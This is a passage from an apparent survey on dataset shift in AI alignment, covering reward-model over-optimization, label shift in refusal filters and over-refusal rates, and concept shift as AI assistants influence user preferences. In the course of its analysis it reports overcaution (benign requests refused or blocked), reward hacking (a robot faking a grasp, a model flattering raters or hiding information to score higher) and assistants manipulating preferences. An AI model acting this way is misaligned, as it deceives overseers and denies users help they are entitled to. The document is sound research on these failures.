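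The curves illustrate Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. One of several causes that Gao and colleagues consider is noise. Even among familiar responses, picking the highest scores favors those that the reward model happens to overrate. Under their assumptions about the noise, this makes the gold score rise more slowly than the reward model predicts but cannot make it fall. They attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may reward length itself, and the policy will lengthen its answers past the point where length helps. Covariate shift therefore explains why the curve turns down, but not all of the shortfall before that point.

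Over-optimization can also occur without a separate reward model. Some later methods train the policy directly on human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods' results, with GPT-4 judging quality.

Gao and colleagues also found that more comparisons led to better gold scores, but they could not find a clean law for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the limit on KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

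√min(log M, K)

Developers should therefore raise the limit K in step with log M. A lower limit gives up some possible improvement, and a higher one risks over-optimization. Aouad and colleagues tested how peak gain grows with M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. If the √log M formula is exact, doubling the gain requires raising M to its fourth power, for example from 600 comparisons to about 130 billion.

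### How much an error can grow

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a limit on the damage that the shift can do. Let e(x) be the reward model's score for x minus the true reward, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Let p(x) be the distribution of the reward model's training data, p′(x) the distribution under the new policy, and w(x) = p′(x)/p(x) the importance weight, which turns the average error under the new policy into an average over the old data:

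Σ p′(x) e(x) = Σ p(x) w(x) e(x)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares:

|Σ p(x) w(x) e(x)| ≤ √(Σ p(x) w(x)²) × √(Σ p(x) e(x)²)

The second root contains the mean squared error in training. The first contains the average squared weight, which equals 1 + χ²(p′‖p). The χ² divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they separate. Tang and colleagues define their coverage coefficient C as √(1 + χ²), with the square root already taken, so

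size of average error ≤ C × √(mean squared error in training)

Suppose the mean squared error is 0.01. If the policy has not moved, C is 1 and the limit is 0.1. If the average squared weight reaches 25, C is 5 and the limit is 0.5, half the scale, even though the reward model's accuracy on its training data has not changed.

A simple case reaches this limit exactly. A reward model that scores 96% of its training data correctly and overrates the other 4% by 0.5 has a mean squared error of 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01. If the new policy writes only responses from the overrated 4%, each with 25 times its old probability, the average squared weight is 0.04 × 25² = 25 and the average error is 0.5. If the reward model had instead overrated every response by 0.1, its mean squared error would have been the same, but the average error would have stayed at 0.1. The bound describes the worst case, but training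 toward high scores pushes the policy toward it by favoring overrated responses.

The bound soon becomes too loose to be useful. In best-of-n sampling from the policy that supplied the training data, the average squared weight is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, if no two responses tie. It is about 25 at n = 50. By about n = 200, the bound in this example reaches 1, the largest error possible on this scale.

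The bound also requires shared support. Language models formally meet this condition because they give every possible response some probability, but the weights can be enormous. If the new policy doubles the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in a 100-token response, the response's weight is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of two coefficients, one for changes in the prompts and one for changes in the policy. Prompts can change independently of the optimizer, as when a company offers its assistant in a new language. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) adapts reward models to such changes by training the network to represent text from the old and new settings alike, using labeled data from the old setting and unlabeled data from the new one. In a move from English to Korean, Thai and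 Chinese, accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 62.1% to 66.1%. The new setting was fixed while the reward model adapted to it, but a policy keeps changing during training.

### Why unlimited data may not be enough

More judgments of the first policy's responses would usually lower the training error in this bound, but Ackermann and colleagues argue that even unlimited judgments of those responses may not prevent over-optimization. They assume that the reward model is misspecified, meaning that it is too simple to reproduce human judgment exactly. The parameters that fit best on the first policy's responses then generally differ from those that fit best on a later policy's. More data from the first policy only brings the reward model closer to the parameters that fit best on that policy's responses.

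Suppose an answer of L hundred words has a quality of 4L − L², which peaks at 200 words, and the reward model can only fit a straight line to quality as a function of length. If the first policy's answers range evenly from 0 to 200 words, the best-fitting line rises by 2 points per hundred words, no matter how many answers people judge. A policy trained on this line will write ever longer answers, although a 400-word answer is no better than an empty one. For answers spread evenly between 200 and 400 words, the best-fitting line falls by 2 points per hundred words, so a reward model refitted to those answers would push the policy back toward shorter ones.

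By Storkey's argument, a reward model that could represent the curve would not have this problem, because enough judgments of short answers would determine the curve's shape everywhere. Ackermann and colleagues' explanation therefore depends on how far real reward models fall short of representing human judgment. They assume this shortfall rather than measure it.

Their correction applies importance weighting to the reward model. After the policy has trained for a while, they refit the reward model on the original comparisons and give each pair of responses the weight

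w = π(a) π(b) / (π₁(a) π₁(b))

where π is the current policy. Because developers know both policies' probabilities, they can calculate the ratio directly, and they need no new judgments. The policy then resumes training against the refitted reward model, with the KL penalty now measured from the current policy instead of π₁.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this with a gold model as judge. The table gives the share of responses that the gold model preferred to a reference response.

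| Task | Language model | Standard RLHF | With correction (three stages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are substantial for summaries and small for chat, but the weights may not explain much of them. The raw weights varied so much that the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 10³⁰ into about 1.07. This made the weights nearly equal, so the refitted reward model learned from almost the same data as before.

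A further comparison, with a single run of each version, supports the same conclusion. Standard training won 59.6% of the time, and the full method won 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty without changing the reward model raised the win rate to 67.5%. If covariate shift were the main obstacle, this should have lowered the win rate, because it let the policy drift further from the judged responses. The usual penalty may have stopped the policy before its performance peaked.

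### New judgments and changing reward models

A more direct remedy is to collect judgments of the new responses. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds, again with a gold model in place of people. In each round, the current policy generated new responses, the gold model compared them, and a new reward model was trained on the comparisons. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence. The gains flattened after three rounds, and a little over-optimization remained after four.

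Reward models trained on the comparisons from all rounds together gave the best results. This is expected under covariate shift, where old judgments remain correct. Restarting each round from the first policy also helped. Policies that continued from an over-optimized predecessor seldom recovered.

Collecting new judgments after every update would be too expensive, so some researchers adapt the reward model during training without them. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) feed the reward model the policy's hidden states, which are the internal values the policy computes for each response. After each training step, their method treats the highest-scoring response to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, then updates a small part of the reward model on these pairs. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) also describes updating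 the reward model and the policy together.

With Llama 3 8B, Huang and colleagues raised the win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 30.2% to 38.2%. In a summarization task with a smaller model, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. Feeding in the hidden states without updating the reward model lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 27.4%.

The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference data also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%. But the updates contain no new human judgments, so a response that the reward model overrates may be labeled as preferred. And because the held-out data are fixed, the improvement doesn't show how accurate the reward model was on the policy's latest responses.

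### Judgments that are wrong from the start

In the gold-model experiments, the gold score is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this setup leaves out another source of over-optimization, the gap between what raters choose and what people want. They cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball without grasping it. A reward model can match its raters perfectly before the policy has moved, when C is still 1, and still have a large error relative to the true reward. Reweighting the raters' choices would preserve the mistake, and asking the same raters about new responses could add to it.

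## Label shift: when the right answers become more or less common

Reward models score whole responses, but many AI systems also make a simpler decision about whether to help with a request at all. This decision has only a few possible answers, so we can ask how often each one is right. In a safety test, half the requests may deserve a refusal, while in everyday use very few do. This difference in frequency is label shift if the requests that deserve a refusal look the same in both settings, and so do the requests that don't.

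Label shift fits errors in help-or-decline decisions better than it fits goal misgeneralization or over-optimization, which are not mainly about how common each answer is. It fits especially well with over-refusal, in which a system declines requests it should have helped with.

### How a change in frequency alters the right answer

In the calendar example, the assistant should decline 5% of internal requests and 80% of external ones. Internal requests are 90% of the total, so declining is right in 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 12.5% of cases. Internal requests make up 36% of the cases where declining is right (0.045/0.125) and about 97.7% of the cases where sharing is right (0.855/0.875).

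Suppose that declining is right when the person asking means to misuse the calendar, and that a wave of scams raises the share of such cases to 50%. The scammers present themselves as earlier ones did, so 36% of their requests still come from accounts inside the company. Bayes' rule gives the new intended rate of sharing for internal requests:

p′(share | internal) = (0.5 × 0.977) / (0.5 × 0.977 + 0.5 × 0.36) ≈ 0.73

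The old rate was 95%. For external requests, the intended rate falls from 20% to about 3%. The intended treatment of scammers and honest colleagues hasn't changed, but an internal address is now weaker evidence of honesty.

*Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2022) gives a general formula for such corrections. With two possible answers and pure label shift, the formula multiplies the odds between them by the same factor for every input. Here the factor is (0.5/0.875) / (0.5/0.125) = 1/7. The odds in favor of sharing fall from 19:1 to 19:7 for internal requests, and from 1:4 to 1:28 for external ones.

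| Setting | Cases where declining is right | Intended sharing, internal | Intended sharing, external |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 12.5% | 95% | 20% |
| More outside partners (covariate shift) | 42.5% | 95% | 20% |
| More scammers (label shift) | 50% | 73% | 3% |
| New privacy rule (concept shift) | 71% | 30% | 20% |

Declining becomes more common in all three new settings, so a change in p(y) is not enough to identify label shift. Neither is a change in p(y|x), because the scams and the privacy rule both lower the intended rate for internal requests. The two can be told apart because the scams divide the odds by 7 for every request, while the privacy rule divides them by about 44 for internal requests and does not change them for external requests.

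### A filter at two base rates

Developers often put a filter in front of a model to catch harmful requests. One such filter might flag 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. In a test with 500 of each, it flags 450 harmful requests and 25 harmless ones, so about 95% of its flags are right. In everyday use, perhaps 1% of requests are harmful. With the same error rates, out of 1,000 requests the filter then flags 9 of the 10 harmful ones and about 50 of the 990 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its flags are right.

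The filter's confidence is also out of date. If it learned from the even mix and rates a request as 90% likely to be harmful, the odds are 9 to 1. When only 1% of requests are harmful, those odds should be divided by 99, which gives a probability of about 8%.

Real filters have the same difficulty. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter in which Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds. It flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. About 44% of the flags would be right if one conversation in 100 were harmful, and about 7% if one in 1,000 were. The assessment also gives each conversation a priority score for human review, and wrong flags do less damage when a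 person checks them than when they block the user automatically.

### Recovering the base rate from the flags

Developers can often estimate the new base rate without labeling any new requests. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduces its method with the example of a program that detects pneumonia in X-rays. In the training data, 0.1% of patients had pneumonia. The following January, the program reports it in 5% of patients, and the clinic wants to know the true rate.

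If q is the unknown share of harmful requests, the filter above flags

share flagged = 0.90q + 0.05(1 − q)

and therefore

q = (share flagged − 0.05) / 0.85

If the filter flags 5.85% of new requests, then q, the share that are harmful, is 1%. With more than two possible answers, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations, one for each answer. If the filter was trained on an even mix of harmful and harmless examples, retraining it for a 1% base rate means using weights p′(y)/p(y) of 0.02 for each harmful example and 1.98 for each harmless one.

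The filter doesn't have to be accurate, but Lipton and colleagues' method depends on three assumptions. First, p(x|y) must stay the same, so that the filter's error rates are the same in deployment as in training. Second, every answer that is right in deployment must also occur in the training data. Third, the filter's outputs must distinguish between the answers. If it flagged harmful and harmless requests equally often, the divisor would be zero.

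Small violations of the first assumption matter most when harmful requests are rare. Suppose harmless requests change slightly and the filter now flags 6% of them. If 1% of requests are actually harmful, the filter flags 6.84% of all requests, and the formula gives an estimated base rate of about 2.2%, more than twice the true rate.

### Measured over-refusal

*Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that, in the developer's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 handled 99.78% of harmful requests safely and refused 0.23% of benign ones. The earlier Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05% of benign requests. If Opus 4.5 refused requests at these rates in everyday use and one request in 1,000 were harmful, about 70% of its refusals would be mistakes. The true share is probably lower, because the model mistakenly refused only requests on potentially sensitive topics, and most everyday requests are about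 other things.

When a request triggers one of Claude Fable 5's filters, a less capable model answers instead. How often this happens depends heavily on the mix of requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reported at the launch in June 2026 that it happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis recorded the switch on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly on science questions, and Vals AI reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. A writer for Understanding AI triggered a filter by asking "What is protein?"

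Lipton and colleagues' correction would fail on such data. If the filter with the 90% and 5% rates flagged every question in a biology test, the formula would give a harmful share of 112%. Harmless questions in a biology test are not typical of harmless requests, so p(x|y) has changed, which changes the false-positive rate.

Anthropic also chose to accept many false positives. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company explains that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. If letting a harmful request through is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, blocking has the lower expected loss whenever the chance that a request is harmful exceeds 1 in 1,001. A filter can therefore work as its developer intends even if most of the requests it blocks are harmless and users want something else.

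In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests. The drop came from a change in the system's behavior, so it is not dataset shift. With the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic still blocked some benign uses on purpose, this time because the model was more capable in cybersecurity.

Comparing models requires a measure that does not depend on the base rate. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. The prompts in each set describe the same task but use different target proteins. The first is a benign human protein, the second is from a dangerous pathogen, and the third is from the most tightly regulated organisms or toxins. Across 19 models given the same prompts, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

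A model may have a high refusal rate because it judges a risky set of prompts carefully or because it refuses almost everything. Weidener and colleagues therefore also report Youden's J, the refusal rate on prompts that should be refused minus the refusal rate on prompts that should not. For the filter above, J is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, the divisor in the formula for q. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, with no improvement in detecting the riskiest prompts.

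### Rare harm categories in a safety-training study

A change in the mix of harmful requests can be mistaken for label shift. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) took three open language models whose safety guardrails had been removed and trained them on pairs of responses, one safe and one unsafe, to make the safe response more likely. Standard training used the pairs in random order, while their method moved from easy pairs to hard ones in three stages and measured the model's progress in each stage against the model from the previous stage.

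They then tested the models on three public sets of harmful prompts and sorted all prompts into harm categories. The categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data together accounted for 14% of that data but 39% of the test data. Malware and cyberattacks, for example, rose from 2.1% to 11.8%.

| Harm categories | Share of training | Share of test | Harmful responses, standard training | Harmful responses, staged training |
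|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each under 5% of training | 14% | 39% | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| All others | 86% | 61% | 16.5% | 4.4% |

The change in the mix of harm categories is covariate shift, because the category is a feature of the request and the models' task was to respond safely. Every training pair prefers the safe response, so if y is the right behavior, its frequency hardly changes between training and test. The change would look like label shift if y were the harm category, because some categories became more common.

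This would not be pure label shift even for a system whose task was to name the category. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell training prompts from test prompts and measured it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random test prompt above a random training prompt. The AUC was between 0.964 and 0.998 for the three test sets. Knowing only each prompt's category would give an AUC of about 0.68 for the test sets combined. Prompts within a category must therefore also have differed between training and test, which means p(x|y) changed.

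The mix of categories also explains little of the harm. If the test prompts had followed the training proportions, with the same rate of harmful responses in each category, a model with standard training would have responded harmfully to about 19% of them instead of 22%. The category with the highest rate, 51.8%, contained prompts that were not clearly harmful, and it made up more than a tenth of the training data. Kumar and colleagues' method reduced the rate by nearly the same proportion in rare categories (about 75%) as in the others (about 73%), although they stress the larger drop in percentage points in the rare ones, 22.2 compared with 12.1. The method did not give rare categories extra weight, so its success is not evidence for reweighting.

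The study also tests whether a model trained only on pairs in which the safe response wins refuses too much in everyday use, as label shift might suggest, since it could learn that refusing is usually right. Over-refusal on a separate set of harmless prompts was at most 1.6% on average for any of the models, with either method. One likely reason is that the models had already learned to be helpful before this training, so the pairs were not their only source of information about how often to help.

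### When the right answer produces the input

Unlabeled data is not enough to tell whether a change is covariate shift or label shift, yet the two assumptions tend to give clearly different estimates, as Tasche notes. The choice between them therefore has to be based on what causes what. Label shift is the natural assumption when the answer produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms.

For conduct, the order is usually reversed, because the situation determines the right action. *RefusalBench* uses fixed rules to assign each prompt a risk level based on the protein it names. If more users start asking about toxins, the result is covariate shift, because p(x) changes while the right answer to each prompt stays the same.

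Label shift fits better if a hidden fact, such as the user's intention, shapes the request and also determines the right response. But people with harmful intentions can change how they write. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. If attackers adapt to a filter, it catches a smaller share of harmful requests, and a formula that still uses a 90% catch rate will underestimate the number of harmful requests.

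A broad answer such as "decline" also covers many kinds of request. If malware requests become more common and requests for private information less common, the typical request that deserves a refusal changes, although declining may be right just as often as before. Splitting "decline" into narrower answers would help, but it adds more frequencies to estimate. Lipton and colleagues give an upper bound on the squared error of their estimated weights. For a perfect classifier and equally common answers, the part of this bound that depends on the amount of unlabeled data grows with the cube of the number of answers, so going from 2 answers to 100 makes that part 125,000 times as large.

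An open-ended agent, which may write code, send messages and use other software over many steps, has far more than 100 possible actions. When it gets a new tool, the right action may be one that never occurred in training. This breaks the second assumption and makes the weight p′(y)/p(y) a division by zero. Label shift can still describe single decisions, such as deciding whether an email is an attack before opening its attachment. In that case, the sender's intention shapes the email, there are few possible answers, and developers can sample emails to check whether attacks still look the way they did in training.

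## The view that the target changes: norms, preferences and AI influence on them

In most of the failures described so far, the situations changed while people's wishes stayed the same. The calendar assistant's new privacy rule was an exception because it was a case of concept shift. Several researchers expect failures from concept shift to matter more as people use AI systems for longer and in more places.

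Such a failure can happen without any mistake in training. The labels were correct when people gave them, the inputs resemble those used in training, and the model may have learned its task perfectly. A more capable model would only follow the old standard more consistently.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, warns against calling a system misaligned because of consequences nobody could have foreseen. He imagines an AI that invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. If Transformers later caused severe harm, that would not show that the AI had acted against anyone's intentions at the time. By the same reasoning, an assistant that followed last year's norm while people still held it was aligned then, but becomes misaligned if it still follows that norm after people have adopted a new one.

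### Change over time, between populations and through AI

The intended target can change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that a society's values shift as new generations replace older ones, and that individuals reorganize their priorities as they age. Großmann points to views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech that were common decades ago but many people now reject.

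The target can also differ between populations. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, describe a language model that recommends a bar for the evening in a region where alcohol is prohibited or socially unacceptable. Suppose a bar is a good suggestion for 80% of the users in training, and the model is then launched in a country where the figure is 20%. If x is only the words of the request, p(y|x) has changed even though nobody has changed their mind. Pooling equal numbers of ratings from both countries would give 50%, which is wrong for both.

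AI systems can change what people want. Kanwal and Tran argue that this is unavoidable, because people form preferences partly by using tools, and tools affect what their users notice and can easily do.

People's choices can change while the target stays the same. Kanwal and Tran review studies in which people favor a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read the equivalent death rate. A company that rewords its questions to raters in this way may change the labels without changing the target. Kanwal and Tran also distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. A runner who takes up swimming after a knee injury may still have the same goal of staying fit. The target has changed if y is the recommended sport, but not if y is whatever serves the person's goal.

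### Preference drift in training data

Developers may collect preference data over months or years, and standard methods give the oldest judgments as much influence as the newest. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, modify direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the methods that do without a separate reward model. Their version multiplies each comparison's contribution to the training loss by

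γ^(T − t − 1)

where t is the time of the comparison, T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a comparison from 14 steps before the newest one counts about half as much.

They tested time-weighted training on survey questions about global issues, with answers from several countries. Over 100 time steps, they gradually shifted the opinions in the data from American to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones, then tested a Llama 2 model on new questions using the final country's opinions. Standard training ranked about 55% of response pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Time-weighted training exceeded 60%. Adding the time step to each prompt, so that the model could in principle learn how opinions had changed, did not meaningfully improve standard training.

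In another experiment, Son and colleagues simulated a sudden change in preferences by labeling the early data with one reward model and the later data with another that often disagreed with it. If the switch comes at step 81 of 100, the data with the new preferences makes up 20% of the total but gets about 65% of the weight at γ = 0.95. When the switch came late and most preferences reversed, the accuracy of the two methods differed by as much as 20%. When few or no preferences changed, the methods performed about equally well.

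This weighting works only if the data include some recent judgments, and it has the drawback of mostly ignoring older ones. In Son and colleagues' theoretical analysis, the bound on the model's shortfall shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. Comparable bounds for stable preferences shrink with the square root, so halving them takes only 4 times as much.

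The experiments show how to train on drifting preferences. They don't measure how fast real preferences drift, because Son and colleagues created the drift themselves, in the first case by treating a difference between countries as a change over time.

### A model of evolving norms

A personal assistant could keep its picture of the user up to date by learning from every conversation. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) studies what happens if the assistant also influences the user. Its simulation usually covers 1,000 people, each with an assistant, and represents values as points in a 60-dimensional space.

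Three points matter for each pair: the user's values V, the assistant's record M of those values, and the social norm E, meaning the values that work best under current conditions. The norm drifts a little at every step and sometimes jumps. Leaving out the influence of neighbors and random changes, the other two points move as follows:

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

The user learns from experience at rate w, which moves V toward the norm. The assistant pulls the user toward its record of the user's past values. The strength of this pull is α, which Tomašev and colleagues call alignment strength. They acknowledge that the term is not standard and that α could also be called AI influence. The assistant updates its record at rate λ, its responsiveness.

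Suppose the norm drifts at a constant speed v. Eventually the user and the assistant move at the same speed but some distance behind. To keep up, the assistant must satisfy λ(V − M) = v, so it trails the user by v/λ. Substituting this into the first equation gives the user's distance from the norm:

user's lag = (v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

Without AI influence, the lag is v/w. The assistant's influence multiplies it by 1 + α/λ, so a strong pull increases the lag most when the record updates slowly. The table applies these equations to one user, with the model's default values of w = 0.05 and v = 0.002. The last column assumes instead that the norm jumps once and then stays constant.

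| Influence (α) | Responsiveness (λ) | User's lag behind the norm | Assistant's lag behind the user | Steps to close half the gap after a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 27 |

In the first three rows, the assistant's distance from the user stays at 0.02 while the user's distance from the norm grows sixfold. In the model, people use an assistant less the further its record is from their values, but a gap of 0.02 lowers the probability of use only to about 99.8%. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because the assistant fits the user so well that the user has no reason to notice that both have fallen behind the norm.

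In the simulations, too, recovery from a sudden change in norms took much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. In one run with an especially large change, a population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α = 0.5 was still far from the new norm when the run ended 120 steps later. Tomašev and colleagues describe this as value lock-in. In the simplified equations, however, the lag is permanent only if the norm keeps moving. If the norm stops, the user always reaches it eventually, although with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1 about 37% of the gap would remain after 120 steps.

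As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose that an assistant reduce its influence when the user falls behind the norm, and update its record faster. In their simulation, doing both let the user adapt. Reducing the influence alone worked less well because the outdated record pulled the user back once the influence returned. A real assistant could not directly measure how far the user is from the norm, and someone who rejects a norm on principle would look the same as someone who has fallen behind.

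### What the simulation can show

Under its assumptions, the simulation shows that an assistant can match its user closely and still hold the user back, and that the ratio α/λ matters more than either number alone. It does not establish whether today's assistants have this effect, because nobody has measured α or λ in real users and a simulated step has no set length in real time.

The result that more influence is always worse under steady drift also depends heavily on the assumption that the assistant only pulls users toward their own past. Real systems can also move people away from their past views. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. An assistant that told its user about a new norm would help the user adapt, but the model has no term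 for this.

The model also assumes that the norm moves in a good direction. Tomašev and colleagues note that if a society's protection of human rights were eroding, attachment to older values might prevent harm. They present the model as a way to find questions for richer simulations and studies of real users, which it cannot replace.

In one extension, the norm responds to the users as well. Institutions gradually adapt to what people value, at a rate κ, so assistants that hold people back also slow the norm. If outside forces alone would move the norm at speed v, its actual speed is

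v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

The norm moves at half the outside speed when κ = w and there is no AI influence, and at one seventh of the outside speed when α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1. In the second case, the assistants help determine the standard they are supposed to meet.

### Predictions that change what they predict

This kind of feedback had already appeared in ordinary prediction tasks. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results when the bank uses a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average error on data from D(θ).

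They illustrate the idea with a biased coin, which we can restate as loans. Let x be +1 for applicants who look risky and −1 for those who look safe. The model predicts a default probability of 1/2 + θx, and the true probability is

P(default | x) = 1/2 + μx + εθx

where μ is the effect of the applicant's own situation and ε the strength of the feedback. The mix of applicants stays the same, but p(y|x) depends on the model, so this is concept shift caused by the predictor.

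With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, 70% of risky applicants default before the bank uses any model. A model trained on that data predicts 70%, but once the bank acts on the prediction, 74% default. Retraining raises the prediction to 74% and the default rate to 74.8%, and further rounds bring both to 75%. Perdomo and colleagues call this point performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes the model. They prove that retraining converges to such a point under certain conditions, chiefly that small changes in the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data.

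At the stable point, the bank's predictions are exactly right, so an accuracy test would not reveal that the feedback has raised the default rate among risky applicants by 5 percentage points.

A performatively optimal model, the one with the lowest performative risk, would be worse for these applicants. It predicts a default rate of about 83%, and about 77% of them default. The predicted rate no longer matches the actual rate, but the average squared error falls from 0.1875 to about 0.183 because the model makes these risky applicants more likely to default, and outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict.

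Stability does not guarantee low error either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding a stable point reach the highest performative risk. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, describes later versions of retraining that slow it down to prevent large jumps or that protect underrepresented groups.

### Whose preferences should count

An AI that influences people's preferences may change the standard by which they judge it. A bank's loan model doesn't have this problem, because its prediction can be checked against whether the loan defaults, even if the prediction helped cause the default. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), the state of the world includes the person's "cognitive state", meaning the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they evaluate what the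 AI does. Each action can change both the outside world and this cognitive state. The same action may therefore receive a different reward depending on which cognitive state is used to evaluate it.

In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, even if he would come to like them. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who wants to see more. If the system stops, he returns to his original state. Bob rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. The first rating is negative because he still has his original preferences then.

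If each moment is scored by Bob's preferences at that moment, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. That is more than he would get from being left alone, so the best policy over three or more steps is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. If only his final preferences count, even a single exposure is justified. If only his initial preferences count, the system leaves him alone, provided he was not already a conspiracy theorist when it learned his preferences.

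| Whose preferences count | Best policy if Bob starts out opposed | Best policy if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | Never show the content | Always show it, even if he later changes his mind |
| Bob's at each moment (three or more steps) | Always show it | Always show it |
| Bob's at the end | Always show it | Always show it |
| Every possible Bob must prefer the policy to inaction | Never show it | Never show it |

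The last rule, which Carroll and colleagues propose, avoids the manipulation in this case but may forbid almost everything in others. They compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Respecting people's initial wishes does not reliably prevent influence either. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet and then encourages him to remain one, although he has come to dislike the life.

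The preference data alone cannot determine whether Bob's earlier or later preferences should count, though readers may feel that the original ones obviously do. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe a case where the influence seems desirable, such as someone who hates exercise until a coach gets them into the habit.

Current training methods make this choice implicitly. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks resemble the second rule in the table, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. RLHF for language models resembles the third, because raters judge a response after they have read it. A model can therefore earn a higher score by flattering raters or hiding information from them.

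AI influence on preferences also limits the usual remedy for concept shift. Son and colleagues' method relies on the newest labels because they are closest to what people want now. If the system has already turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories, and retraining on his answers will teach the system to satisfy a preference it created.

### Großmann's performative target shift

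Großmann uses the term performative target shift for cases where an AI system's actions influence the preferences and values by which people will judge its later behavior. His example is that widespread use of AI may gradually make people more willing to let AI systems act on their own. Deployment then changes which answers are right, p(y|x), whereas in over-optimization training changed the reward model's inputs, p(x).

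The idea is part of his wider claim that human values do not define a unique, static target for alignment. He separates three problems. People disagree about what the target should be, developers have trouble finding out what people want, and the target itself changes. Only the last is necessarily concept shift. Disagreement becomes concept shift when a system moves between groups with different views, or when one group gains influence over the target. When developers have trouble finding out what people want, a system can end up with the wrong labels even if the target never changes.

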